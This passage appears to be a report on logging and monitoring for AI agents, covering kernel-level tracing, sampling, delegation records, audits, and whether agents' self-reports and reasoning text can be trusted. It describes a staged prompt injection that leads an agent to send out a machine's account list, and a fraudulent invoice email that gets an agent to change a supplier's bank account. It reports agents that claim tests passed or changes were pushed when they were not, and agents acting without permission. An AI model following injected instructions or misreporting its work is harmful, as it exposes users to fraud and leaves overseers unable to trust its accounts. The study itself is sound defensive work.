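One set of these probes attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies the messages that the agent sends to the model just before they are encrypted, and the replies just after they are decrypted. Another set records program launches, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only the events from the agent's process and its descendants, because a busy machine produces far too many others.

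AgentSight then joins the two streams and gives the result to a second language model, which judges whether the actions fit the task. In one test, a programming agent had to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. This was one staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model raises false alarms.

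AgentSight suits programming agents, which do much of their work by starting programs and editing files. In the invoice run, its copy of the model traffic would be very useful because it would contain the email and the request to change the account number. The kernel events would add little, since they would mostly show a connection to the database server. Much as with the forensic set of fields, someone would also have to look after a copy of every email that passed through the model.

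### What recording costs

To measure AgentSight's overhead, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Code three tasks and ran each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

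The average is 2.9%, but three runs are too few to trust a difference this small. Agents vary a lot from run to run even without recording. In the XPerf study, a programming agent received the same requests twice with the same random seed, and the number of model calls per request still differed by 12.9 on average. The 1.1-second difference in the code-writing task could come from the model instead of AgentSight, and the AgentSight paper doesn't report how much individual times varied.

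In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by testing without a model. Their test program starts processes and reads, writes and renames files. It repeats this sequence 1,000 times, and they measured it over 90 rounds. Their eBPF monitor added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time, depending on the machine and how the monitor stored its data. The lowest figure had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

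The test program does only the kind of work that the monitor records, whereas agents spend much of their time waiting for a model. Hong found that waiting took up about 47% to 78% of running time, depending on the framework. The monitor should therefore slow a typical agent less than it slowed the test program, and a few per cent is a reasonable upper estimate for ordinary programming work. None of these measurements includes storing the records or running the second model that AgentSight uses to read them.

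### Joining the records

In their survey of log analysis, Wang and colleagues find that most systems record from inside and only a few also record from outside. Outside records usually contain little information about the agent, so an analyst must first work out which run they belong to.

The most reliable method is Dapper's, which passes the trace identifier along with the work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can do this for shell commands, so that any OpenTelemetry spans a command produces appear beneath the span of the tool call that ran it. Claude Code doesn't pass on its other OpenTelemetry settings, so the command needs its own setting for where to send its spans. The same method would help with the five IT agents that each write their own log. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* notes that passing the trace identifier between agents would make it simple to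 follow a request.

Adding an identifier later can take a lot of work. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports on agents in regulated financial systems whose MCP tools had no place for a case number, so the developers had to change every tool to accept the number and pass it on, then test and validate each tool again. A tool's name can also differ between the agent's trace and the server's log. *GatewayBench* (2026) explains that gateways that merge several servers' tools into one list prefix each tool's name with its server's name, so the trace might contain `erp_update_supplier` where the server's own log has `update_supplier`.

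Without a shared identifier, software has to infer which records belong together. AgentSight combines three clues:

- **Process lineage:** whether the program that acted descends from the agent's process.
- **Timing:** whether the action came shortly after a model's reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching content:** whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action.

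Timing is the weakest of the three. In *TraceLab*'s Codex data, tool calls spend a median of 0.13 seconds outside actual execution, but one call in a hundred spends 10 seconds or more. If a delay that long is a wait for approval, the action starts long after AgentSight's window has closed. These may be the actions an investigator most wants to trace, because someone thought they needed approval. A half-second window will also match the wrong records if a gateway's clock is one second ahead of the harness's. Hong avoided this by putting all measurements on a common clock.

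Process lineage fails when work passes from one program to another through a file. Cui and colleagues tested this with an agent whose script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program on the same machine then read. Langfuse, a popular tool for recording inside applications, did not record the second program because nobody had set that program up to report to Langfuse. Agent-Warden marks the agent's process, then copies the mark to any file the process writes and to any program that reads the file. It reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs.

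Cui and colleagues designed this scenario to go beyond what Langfuse records, so it shows that the gap exists but not how often it matters. Agent-Warden also misses some activity, including some faster ways of reading and writing files, such as mapping a file directly into memory, and it records nothing about prompts. It marks a parent process whenever a marked child ends, even if the parent didn't use the child's output, so some of the links it records will be false.

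### Sampling before and after a run

To save space, a company may keep the traces of only some runs. In head-based sampling, the software decides at the start of a run, usually at random, whether to keep its trace. In tail-based sampling, it decides at the end, when the whole trace is available.

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that a system doesn't need all its traces if the large majority of requests finish acceptably fast and without errors. This reasoning, like that behind Dapper's sampling, holds for common faults but not for rare harmful runs.

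Suppose the accounts agent completes 50,000 runs, which at 300 a day takes about five and a half months. Five of them are harmful, and the company keeps a random 1%. Each harmful run has a 99% chance of ending up among the deleted ones, so the probability of keeping at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9%. The company will most likely keep about 500 traces of harmless runs and none of the fraud. Raising the share helps only slowly:

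| Share of runs kept | Chance of keeping at least one harmful run | Chance of keeping all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Even if someone read all 500 traces and found nothing wrong, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of runs are harmful. Up to about 300 of the 50,000 runs could still be harmful.

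Random sampling gets worse when several agents share a task and each samples its traces independently. If three agents each keep 1% of their traces, only one run in a million will have all three parts. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends parent-based sampling, in which the first program decides whether to keep the trace and every later program follows that decision.

Tail-based sampling can do much better, but only if the rule for keeping a run catches the harmful ones. Typical rules keep runs with errors or unusual delays. *Gleaner* (2026), a paper on sampling for web services, criticises existing methods for relying almost entirely on coarse information about spans, such as status and timing. This weakness is serious for agents. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and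 reimburses it, with every span reporting success. The invoice fraud would also show no errors, so if the company kept all runs with errors plus a random 1% of the rest, it would have only a 4.9% chance of keeping any of the five runs.

A rule based on the content of the run would work better. If the agent changes an account number in 4% of runs, as in the earlier example, the company could keep the traces of all 2,000 of those runs and a random 1% of the other 48,000. That comes to 2,480 traces, about 5% of the total, and it includes all five harmful runs if each one changed an account number. If two of the five were a different kind of fraud that didn't involve changing an account number, the chance of keeping at least one of them would be about 2%.

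Tail-based sampling is also harder when runs are long. A web request may take a second, but an agent's run can pause overnight while it waits for an approval. The software must then either hold the trace that long or decide whether to keep it before the payment has happened. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes selecting individual spans instead of keeping or deleting whole traces. The company could keep the spans for account changes and payments from every run and delete those for routine look-ups.

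Whatever rule it uses, the company should record why it kept each trace. *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026) notes that tracing systems typically discard this reason once they have chosen which traces to keep. In the example above, 2,000 of the 2,480 stored traces contain a changed account number. An analyst who didn't know the rule would conclude that the agent changes account numbers in 81% of its runs, when the true figure is 4%. If the reason is recorded on each trace, the analyst can count every randomly chosen run as 100 runs and calculate the correct percentage.

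The accounts agent doesn't need to sample, since the forensic records of 50,000 runs take only about 12 GB. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling for model and agent calls in general, and suggests it mainly for systems that produce more than a few hundred traces a second. For 50,000 runs of 200 model calls each, the inputs come to about 1.1 TB, but storing each piece of text only once would save most of that space while keeping every run.

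## What current logging frameworks leave out

Keeping every trace doesn't recover facts that no program recorded. In the invoice run, the company could store all 14 spans for years and still not know who authorised step 4. Some of these gaps come from one product's default settings, but others are common to most published designs.

### Ten criteria for comparing frameworks

Wang and colleagues compare 16 studies of agent logging against ten yes-or-no criteria. The first three criteria in the table cover where a framework records, the next five cover what it records, and the last two cover how it records. The examples come from the invoice run.

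| Criterion | What the framework has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Group the events of one run | All 14 spans carry "run-0417" |
| Invocation | Record single model calls and tool calls | `update_supplier` ran |
| Communication | Record messages or handoffs between agents | A reading agent passes the invoice to a paying agent |
| Execution context | Record the changing state of an agent or workflow | What the agent held in memory at step 4 |
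| Input and result | Record prompts, arguments and replies | The new account number |
| Runtime metadata | Record times, tokens or cost | 190 ms |
| Reasoning | Record plans or reasons that the agent states | "The invoice has new bank details, so I will update them" |
| Permission information | Record the rights and limits that decide whether an action is allowed | Agents may edit supplier records |
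| Integrated instrumentation | Record from inside the agent or harness | A wrapper around `update_supplier` |
| Boundary interception | Record from outside, at a gateway or system boundary | A copy of the request at the gateway |

A framework gets credit only for information it records explicitly. For example, an agent's name doesn't count as permission information, and a status of "success" doesn't count as a result.

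Most of the frameworks record one agent's model calls and tool calls well, including their inputs, results and timings. They record reasoning, permissions and links across agents less often. Wang and colleagues name two studies that record reasoning, three that record permissions and five that record links across agents. They also name four that intercept at a boundary and two that combine this with recording from inside. These are examples, so the totals may be somewhat higher. The 16 are research papers, and commercial products may have different gaps.

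The criteria are fairly easy to meet. A framework can satisfy "permission information" by recording that the agent had write access, without naming who granted it. None of the ten criteria requires a log to show how old a remembered fact was, which version of the instructions the agent had, or whether a tool's reply matched what happened in the outside system.

### Authority and delegation

Suppose clerk 17 asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the head of purchasing has already given the agent a standing instruction to keep supplier records up to date. The agent changes the account number at step 4 of the run that the clerk started, but it may have done so under the standing instruction. The trace identifier can't be used to tell whose permission the change was made under, because a single run can draw on several people's permission.

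*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines delegation as a lasting permission that a person or service gives an agent, and that can outlive any one run. The paper proves that ordinary logs can't in general show which delegation an action belongs to. If a log records *n* actions while two delegations are in force, and no recorded field depends on the delegation, each action could belong to either one, so the log fits 2ⁿ different assignments. For the six tool calls of the invoice run, that is 2⁶ = 64 assignments.

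The proof assumes that logs don't reveal the delegation, but real logs often contain a user name or session identifier, which may reveal it. Mishra and Sharad reply that session identifiers fail when agents start other agents with their own sessions, when retries create several sessions for one delegation, and when an agent passes on part of its authority. A plain session identifier can't show that one delegation came from another.

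The first example fails to distinguish grouping events by trace from grouping them by tool. Its six events fall into two traces, one of which contains exactly the events from the file-storage tool, so both methods produce the same groups. A later example does distinguish them. An agent makes five calls to two tools within a short time, and each call has its own trace. Grouping by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five, but the log doesn't show which is right.

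To test such guesses, Mishra and Sharad generated artificial activity for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions in one kind of workload and 4% in another. In the third, each delegation happened to produce a single connected trace, and the method typically recovered everything. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about how well the stronger methods did. The measure also penalizes missing actions but not wrongly included ones, so a method that put every action into one group would score 100%. Mishra and Sharad designed the workloads to make guessing hard, so the results show that grouping by trace can fail badly, but not how often it fails in a real company.

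The proposed remedy is a gateway that gives each delegation an identifier, ties it to an authenticated person or service, and records the identifier with every tool call. If one delegation creates another, the gateway records the parent. If the gateway can't identify the delegation, it marks it as unknown instead of leaving the field empty. It also separates what it has established itself from labels the agent supplied, which it treats as untrusted.

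With such a gateway, the record of step 4 might contain "delegation D-12, head of purchasing". The company would know whose permission the agent used, but not whether she meant it to cover an account number from an unverified email. Mishra and Sharad accept that when a malicious document misleads an agent, their system still attributes the resulting actions to the delegation in force. The system also records nothing about actions that bypass the gateway.

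### Handoffs between agents and companies

Suppose the accounts agent asks another company's agent to check the new account number, and the answer is "verified". The accounts agent's log will contain that same word whether the other agent phoned the supplier or only checked that the number has the right length.

Agents often send such requests through Agent2Agent, a protocol in which each agent publishes a short description of its skills and others send it tasks. Even if the request includes a trace identifier, the receiving agent's log won't show how much of the clerk's authority came with the task unless that is also in the request.

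The calling agent's harness can record the exact request, the reply, the other agent's identity and the delegation it passed on. It can also request the identifier of the other agent's run, which is useful later only if it leads to a record that still exists.

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports an early 2026 audit of Agentverse, a hosting platform with over 36,000 registered agents. The platform kept execution logs only for a rolling window, with no searchable history. If the checking agent ran there, its log might be gone by the time the real supplier asked for its money. A contract between the two companies should therefore specify what each side records, how long it keeps the records and who may see them.

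### Memory and errors that appear late

Many agents have a memory, a store of notes that outlasts a run. Suppose the agent saves the note "S-208 is now paid to the account ending in 7754" at the end of the fraudulent run. Two months later, another run reads the note and pays the fraudster again. The second run's trace doesn't show the email or the change of account number. An investigator would need the first run's trace to understand the second payment, but nothing in the second trace identifies the first run.

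*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* divides the life of a memory into six phases: writing it, storing it, retrieving it, acting on it, sharing it, and forgetting it or rolling it back. A trace with one span for "read memory" covers only retrieval. To undo the damage from a false note in memory, a company also has to know which runs read it and whether any of them copied it elsewhere.

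OpenTelemetry spans don't record how fresh a retrieved memory is. This matters because retrieval usually favours memories that resemble the current question. *Towards an Agent Operating System* warns that similarity is a poor guide to freshness, and that an outdated memory that matches closely can lead to irreversible actions.

This helps explain how an error at step 3 may become visible only at step 18. Suppose an agent has to pay a foreign supplier. At step 3 it reads an old note that the supplier's account is in euros. Steps 4 to 17 match the invoice to an order, check the quantities and calculate the tax. None of these steps uses the account's currency, so they all succeed. At step 18 the agent sends euros to an account that now accepts only Swedish kronor, and the bank rejects the payment.

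Only the span for step 18 shows an error, although that step did exactly what the earlier note implied. An engineer working backwards from it has to check 14 harmless steps before reaching the cause. If the record links the currency in step 18 to the note in step 3, and shows that the note was two years old, the engineer can go straight to the note.

Each memory read should therefore record the note's identifier, its version, and the time and run in which an agent wrote it. Each write should record the note's source. These fields would let the company find every run that had read the false note about S-208. They wouldn't reveal that the note was false, since even a note written five minutes before it is used can be copied from a fraudulent email.

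### What the model received

The company's instructions may require the agent to confirm new account numbers by phone, but the harness may have dropped that rule when it shortened the input before step 4. The model would then not have received the rule in the call that requested the update. If the log contains the instruction file, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the rule.

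A log can misrepresent the model's input if the software records the conversation before the harness trims it, summarises it or adds retrieved documents. There is no settled method for choosing what to drop. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that a fact from step 1 may be critical at step 19, and that nobody can know this in advance because it depends on how the agent's reasoning develops.

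The harness should therefore record each input at the last moment before sending it, along with a list of what it removed or summarised. For the missing sentence, an entry such as "m4: instructions, section 6, dropped to save space" would show that a simple configuration fault explains the puzzling decision. If the model's provider then adds its own instructions or filters the input, only the provider can record that.

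### Real effects and refused actions

The recorded result of a tool call may not match what happened. Suppose the agent calls `pay_invoice`, the bank makes the payment, and the connection fails before the bank's reply arrives. The harness records a timeout, and the agent tries again and receives "paid". The trace shows one failed call and one successful call, which looks like one payment, but the bank has made two.

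Reading a value back, as the company did with the account number, works for data in the company's own database. For a payment, the harness should store the bank's transaction identifier, and a separate program should later compare the trace with the bank statement. The result should be added to the log as a new event, because it may arrive days after the run ends.

Tools can also have effects that their descriptions don't mention. For example, `update_supplier` might release older payments that were waiting for valid bank details. *Towards an Agent Operating System* proposes that the platform classify each tool call as reversible, compensable by a later action, or irreversible, and require stronger authorisation for irreversible calls. Logging this class would also help investigators, who could start with the irreversible actions.

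Logs can also omit actions that an agent attempted but never carried out. A tool span describes an execution, so if the harness refuses a request before the tool starts, there may be no span. The request then appears only in the model's output, which OpenTelemetry does not record by default. As a result, an agent that tried 40 times to pay a blocked account could look the same in the log as one that never tried.

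A separate decision event fixes this by recording the requested action, the decision, the rule or person behind it and the time, whether or not the tool then ran. Actions that the agent considered but never requested are harder to record. They appear only in its reasoning text, if at all, and that text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### Versions of the agent

An agent can keep the same name while its model, tools and skills change, and its behaviour depends on all three. Skills are files of reusable instructions that the agent loads when needed. *Towards an Agent Operating System* cites a finding that running skills with a mismatched model reduced task performance by 15%. An investigator who knows only that "accounts-agent" made a change can't tell whether a recent skill update contributed to it.

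Dey and Viradecha found that Agentverse kept no history of the code versions developers deployed. Someone investigating an old run there would have to rely on the developer having kept a copy.

At the start of each run, the harness could record a manifest listing the exact versions of the model, instructions, tool descriptions, skills, settings and the harness itself. The company can store each distinct manifest and its files once and put a short reference to them on every run. If a manifest and its files take up 20,000 bytes and change every week, they add up to about 1 MB a year. A run that waits overnight for an approval may continue under new instructions, so the harness should record a new reference whenever the manifest changes during a run.

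A manifest can't show every change to a rented model, because the provider may alter the service without changing the model's name. The company would notice such a change only by repeating a fixed set of test tasks and comparing the results.

### The same field with different meanings

Filling these gaps in one framework doesn't make its records comparable with another's. Wang and colleagues find that existing methods achieve structural uniformity, where records have the same fields and types, more often than semantic equivalence, where those fields mean the same thing.

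Suppose two vendors' agents each request 1,000 tool calls. For each agent, a person refuses 50 of the calls, and 20 of the remaining 950 fail. Vendor A creates a span for every request and marks refusals as errors. Vendor B creates a span only when a tool starts. Both record errors in `error.type` and produce valid records. A company comparing the two would calculate an error rate of 70/1,000 = 7% for A and 20/950 = 2.1% for B, although the agents behaved identically.

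Converting both logs to a common format would not correct this. Wang and colleagues describe two such formats, ADP and VCC, which turn records from different agents into shared types such as "action" and "observation". Each source needs its own conversion rules, and someone has to extend them when a new source uses actions differently. If the rules for vendor B don't account for the refused requests, the converted log will still give 2.1%.

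A schema should therefore define when software writes a value as well as the value's type. For `error.type`, the definition would have to cover refusals, timeouts and calls that succeed on a second attempt. The company can check this by sending the same scripted requests through both products and comparing the records line by line.

### Omissions on purpose

Vendors can reply that they leave some of this out deliberately, because of cost, privacy or trade secrecy.

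The cost argument is strongest for the complete content of long runs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes an agent that recommends which traces to delete, since keeping unneeded ones raises storage costs. The argument is weak for records of authority. In a small test deployment, Mishra and Sharad's delegation data and other added fields took 247 bytes per event, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls. The six tool calls of the invoice run would take 1,482 bytes, or about 0.16 GB for a year's 109,500 runs. The company could afford this storage even if a large deployment needed several times as much.

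Privacy is a better argument, and it applies to agents' internal messages as well as emails. These messages may contain personal data that never reaches the final answer. Wang and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a study that measures exposure in internal messages separately from exposure in final outputs. Copying every internal message into a log creates another place from which the data could leak.

But a log can omit content and still record the omission. CapChain, another system in the survey, removes fields that an agent has no permitted purpose for receiving and records each decision. An investigator who reads "customer address removed under rule 9" knows that the address existed. Delegation records don't need message content, but they too need access controls because they reveal which employee gave which instruction.

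Trade secrecy can justify withholding the wording of a vendor's instructions or the workings of its model, but it doesn't justify hiding that they changed or which customer's permission the agent used. The vendor can publish a version number and a hash of its instructions, computed with a secret key, so that a buyer can check whether two runs used the same instructions without reading them. The vendor could also agree to show the text to an independent investigator after a serious loss.

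### A test with planted events

A buyer can find most of these gaps before signing a contract by planting known events in a trial run, asking fixed questions about them, and counting how many someone can answer from the log alone. Mishra and Sharad scored their methods similarly, by comparing each one's grouping with a separate record of the true delegations.

1. Write the questions before looking at the vendor's logs.
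2. Build a trial with test accounts and plant the events that the questions ask about.
3. Keep the correct answers in a separate file, including the time of each event.
4. Give the log, the schema and the questions to someone who didn't see the trial.
5. Count right answers, wrong answers and questions with no answer.

Wrong answers are worth counting separately from missing ones, because an investigator can look elsewhere for a fact they know is missing but will stop looking if they trust a misleading record.

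If a live agent behaves well and asks a person about the new account number, step 4 never happens and the buyer can't answer the question about it. The buyer can avoid this by replacing the model with a script that returns fixed replies, while the harness, tools and logging software run as usual.

For the invoice run, the script repeats the seven steps with a few additions. Another clerk uses the same agent at the same time. Before step 4, the agent reads a 14-month-old note from its memory. Before step 6, it requests a payment of 48,000 euros. A spending limit blocks the payment, and the harness returns the refusal to the model. The agent then requests the correct amount, 4,800 euros. The test bank makes this payment but sends no reply, so the agent pays again.

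The table compares three logs: an OpenTelemetry trace with default settings, the same trace with message content, and a trace with message content and the company's own fields from the record of step 4. The scores are predictions from the fields in each log, not results of a real trial.

| Question | Correct answer | Default trace | With content | With content and own fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
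| Which tool ran at step 4? | `update_supplier` | Right | Right | Right |
| Which model responded? | The model named in the script | Right | Right | Right |
| Which account number did the agent enter? | Ending in 7754 | No answer | Right | Right |
| Where did the number come from? | The invoice in the email | No answer | Right | Right |
| Did a limit refuse any payment? | Yes, 48,000 euros | Wrong: "no" | Right | Right |
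| Who authorised step 4? | Clerk 17 started the run, a rule allowed the edit, nobody approved it | No answer | No answer | Right |
| How old was the note from memory? | 14 months | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| How many payments did the bank make? | Two | Wrong: "one" | Wrong: "one" | Wrong: "one" |
| **Right / wrong / no answer** | | **2 / 2 / 4** | **5 / 1 / 2** | **6 / 1 / 1** |

With message content turned on, a reader can use the trace to answer three more questions, but not the one about authority. The trace can contain the full email and every argument of `update_supplier` without recording the rule that let the agent use them. The company's own fields record that rule.

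The totals depend on which questions the buyer chose, so a product that scores six isn't necessarily better than one that scores five. For an agent that handles payments, the buyer might reject any product that fails the questions about authority and the number of payments, whatever its total. The buyer should also change the names, amounts and planted events for each vendor, since a vendor that knew them could add only the fields it needed to pass.

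Even the fullest log in this trial needs two fixes. The memory tool has to record when an agent wrote each note, and the company has to compare its traces with the bank's statement. The buyer can then rerun the same script to check that both fixes work.

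## How far the agent's own words can serve as evidence

Answering questions from a log takes time, even when the log is complete. Reading the agent's final message is quicker, since it is short and in plain language. But the agent wrote that message itself, so the company needs to know how far to rely on it.

A run can leave three accounts of the same work:

- **The stated plan** is what the agent writes that it will do, either in ordinary sentences or as a task list.
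- **The log** lists the tool calls that the agent made.
- **The self-report** is the final message, in which the agent describes what it did and what came of it.

The agent writes the plan and the self-report. The harness writes the log, but the log can still contain the agent's words. If `update_supplier` had a field for the reason and the model filled it with "confirmed by telephone", the log would prove that the model wrote this, but not that anyone had telephoned.

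### Comparing plans, logs and reports

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these accounts in 5,851 sessions in which developers used programming agents on their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

A language model split the plans into steps and the final messages into claims. Software then sorted every step, tool call and claim into one of six types: reading, writing, executing, network access, organising work and other. This turned the plan, the tool calls and the final message into sequences such as "read, write, execute", which could be compared.

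*P* is the plan, *L* is the log, *R* is the report, and |*P*| is the number of steps in *P*. LCS(*P*, *L*) is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both *P* and *L*, possibly with other steps in between.

**Divergence** is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order:

Div = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

**Omission** is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report matches:

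Om = 1 − (number of matched actions) / |*L*|

**Repair** is positive if the report fits the plan better than it fits the log, and negative if it fits the log better:

Rep = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and run the tests. It edits the file, then reads and edits a second file, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited and tested the code. The plan is "write, execute", the log is "write, read, write", and the report is "write, execute". Divergence is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, omission is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

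In a further test, a language model read only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the list's score "recoverability". It is 1 for a perfect list and falls with every missing or wrong entry.

| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |
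| Recoverability | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |

On average, then, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader could recover roughly a fifth of the log from it.

Omissions in an agent's report are only a weak sign that the developer will later correct the agent's code. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed that code, and divergence was unrelated to such corrections.

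### Short reports and missing steps

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a high omission score isn't a fault in itself, because a summary is supposed to be short. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even a perfectly accurate report of that size would score at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, and the median score was 0.95.

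Recoverability has a similar limit. A reader who correctly listed four of 59 actions would score 2 × 4/(4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the median of 0.14. Both results mainly show that reports are much shorter than logs.

In the invoice run, the log has six tool calls and the report makes one claim, "invoice paid", which matches the sixth. Omission is therefore 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Here is how that report compares with two others that the agent could have written:

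| Report | Omission, all six calls | Omission, steps 4 and 6 only |
|---|---|---|
| "Invoice paid" | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| "Read the email, extracted the invoice, looked up the supplier, checked the amount and paid" | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| "Changed the supplier's account number and paid the invoice" | 0.67 | 0 |

The longest report has by far the lowest omission score over all six calls, but a reader would still miss the fraud. The last column is a better guide because it counts only the two calls that changed something outside the agent.

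Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting whole folders, or about one for every five sessions. That is few enough to fit in a short report. They didn't measure how many of these commands the reports mentioned, which would be more useful to know than the overall figure.

Divergence can miss step 4 as well. Suppose the agent's plan had listed only the other five tool calls. All five appear in the log in the planned order, so divergence is zero, even though the agent also made an unplanned change. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich have a separate rate for unplanned types of action, but it averaged 87%, largely because logs are much longer than plans. A high value would therefore be unlikely to draw attention to the account number.

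### Reports that resemble an abandoned plan

Reports resembled the plan more than the log in only 38.7% of sessions. But the repair score tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The median score was negative where agents had followed their plans exactly and positive where they had departed from them most. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when an agent abandons it.

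Part of this rise comes from the formula. If divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in order. Anything that the report shares with the plan is then in the log too, so repair can't be above zero. In general, repair can be at most

|*P*| × Div / |*R*|

A score can be clearly positive only after execution has departed from the plan. But scores were positive at high divergence, which the formula doesn't guarantee, so some of the effect is probably real. To find out how much, researchers could pair each plan and log with a report from a different session and measure how much repair still rises with divergence.

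The result doesn't show that agents mean to deceive. A model might produce such reports because it learned to write coherent stories, or because it builds its summary from the plan. The cause matters little to the company, because either way a step that appears in both the plan and the report may be missing from the log.

### A claim checker that failed

Comparing sequences doesn't show whether a particular claim is true. To test that, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched claims to logged actions by fixed rules where they could, and a language model decided most of the rest, about 53% of all claims. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, without seeing its answers:

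| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **By hand: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **By hand: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The model and the manual check agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.185. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that failed the manual check.

The model labeled 35.3% of claims in the whole collection as unsupported. Because the check failed, this figure can't show how often agents make false reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich regard it as a lower bound, because the model was too lenient, and draw no conclusion from it. An unsupported claim can also be true, as when an agent reports "all tests pass" without running them and they would in fact pass.

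The failure matters much less for omission. Some of the matches came from the same model, but even if every claim had matched a different action, a typical report would still have left out 93% of the log.

The claims checked by hand are more informative than the percentage. One agent said that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log showed no push.

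These cases suggest how to check a self-report against the log. A claim about an action, such as "posted a comment", needs a matching tool call. A claim about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", needs a record of the action that verified it. Claims about outcomes made up 32% of all claims in the study. A claim that something didn't happen, such as "I changed no supplier data", requires a search of the whole log, and the result is less reliable if the log is incomplete.

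### What reasoning text adds to a log

The log of step 4 records that the agent changed the account number, but not why. The model may have written a reason before it acted. If it wrote "The invoice has new bank details, so I will update them", that would suggest the agent treated the email as sufficient authority. An investigator would instead check the agent's memory if the reason was "These details were confirmed last month".

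AlSayyad and colleagues argue that agents may deviate from expectations when nobody monitors their reasoning, and their AgentTrace extracts the agent's stated reasoning into "cognitive" records. But this text is another output of the model, so the label doesn't establish that it records how the model reached its decision.

An agent's reasoning text may help a monitor detect unauthorised actions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents acted without permission against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its monitoring of reasoning text would probably have caught the activity if it had been running, but this is the company's own judgement after the event. A proper test would compare a monitor that sees reasoning and actions with one that sees only actions, and Davies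 and Bearman recommend that developers report this comparison.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may do no better than a simple rule that ignores it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave models questions with a hint attributed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor that read the reasoning text correctly identified which answers had changed. A simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the experiment didn't show that the reasoning text had helped.

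A monitor can also misjudge text that it has access to. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked a panel of three language models to grade analyses of security flaws in code. The panel saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the panel agreed with the human reviewers 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have agreed with them 53% of the time.

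According to one analysis, a special character hidden in the input would make a program write past the end of its memory. The panel unanimously accepted this claim, although the mistake was visible in the reasoning text. Two human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops reading at that character.

### Whether reasoning text reflects what drove the answer

Researchers call reasoning text *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In the invoice run, the model might write that it acted because the supplier's record was out of date, when it actually acted because the email said "urgent, pay today". The log can't show which was the real reason, since both the record and the email were in the model's input.

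In a common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the researcher assumes that the hint influenced it and checks whether the reasoning text mentions that influence.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young himself tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases that he could grade, and the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

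The rate also depends heavily on the grader. A single language model judged that the text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases. Another method, which searched for telltale phrases and then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3% on the same cases. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor's opinion as acknowledgment, while the single model had to judge whether the answer depended on that opinion.

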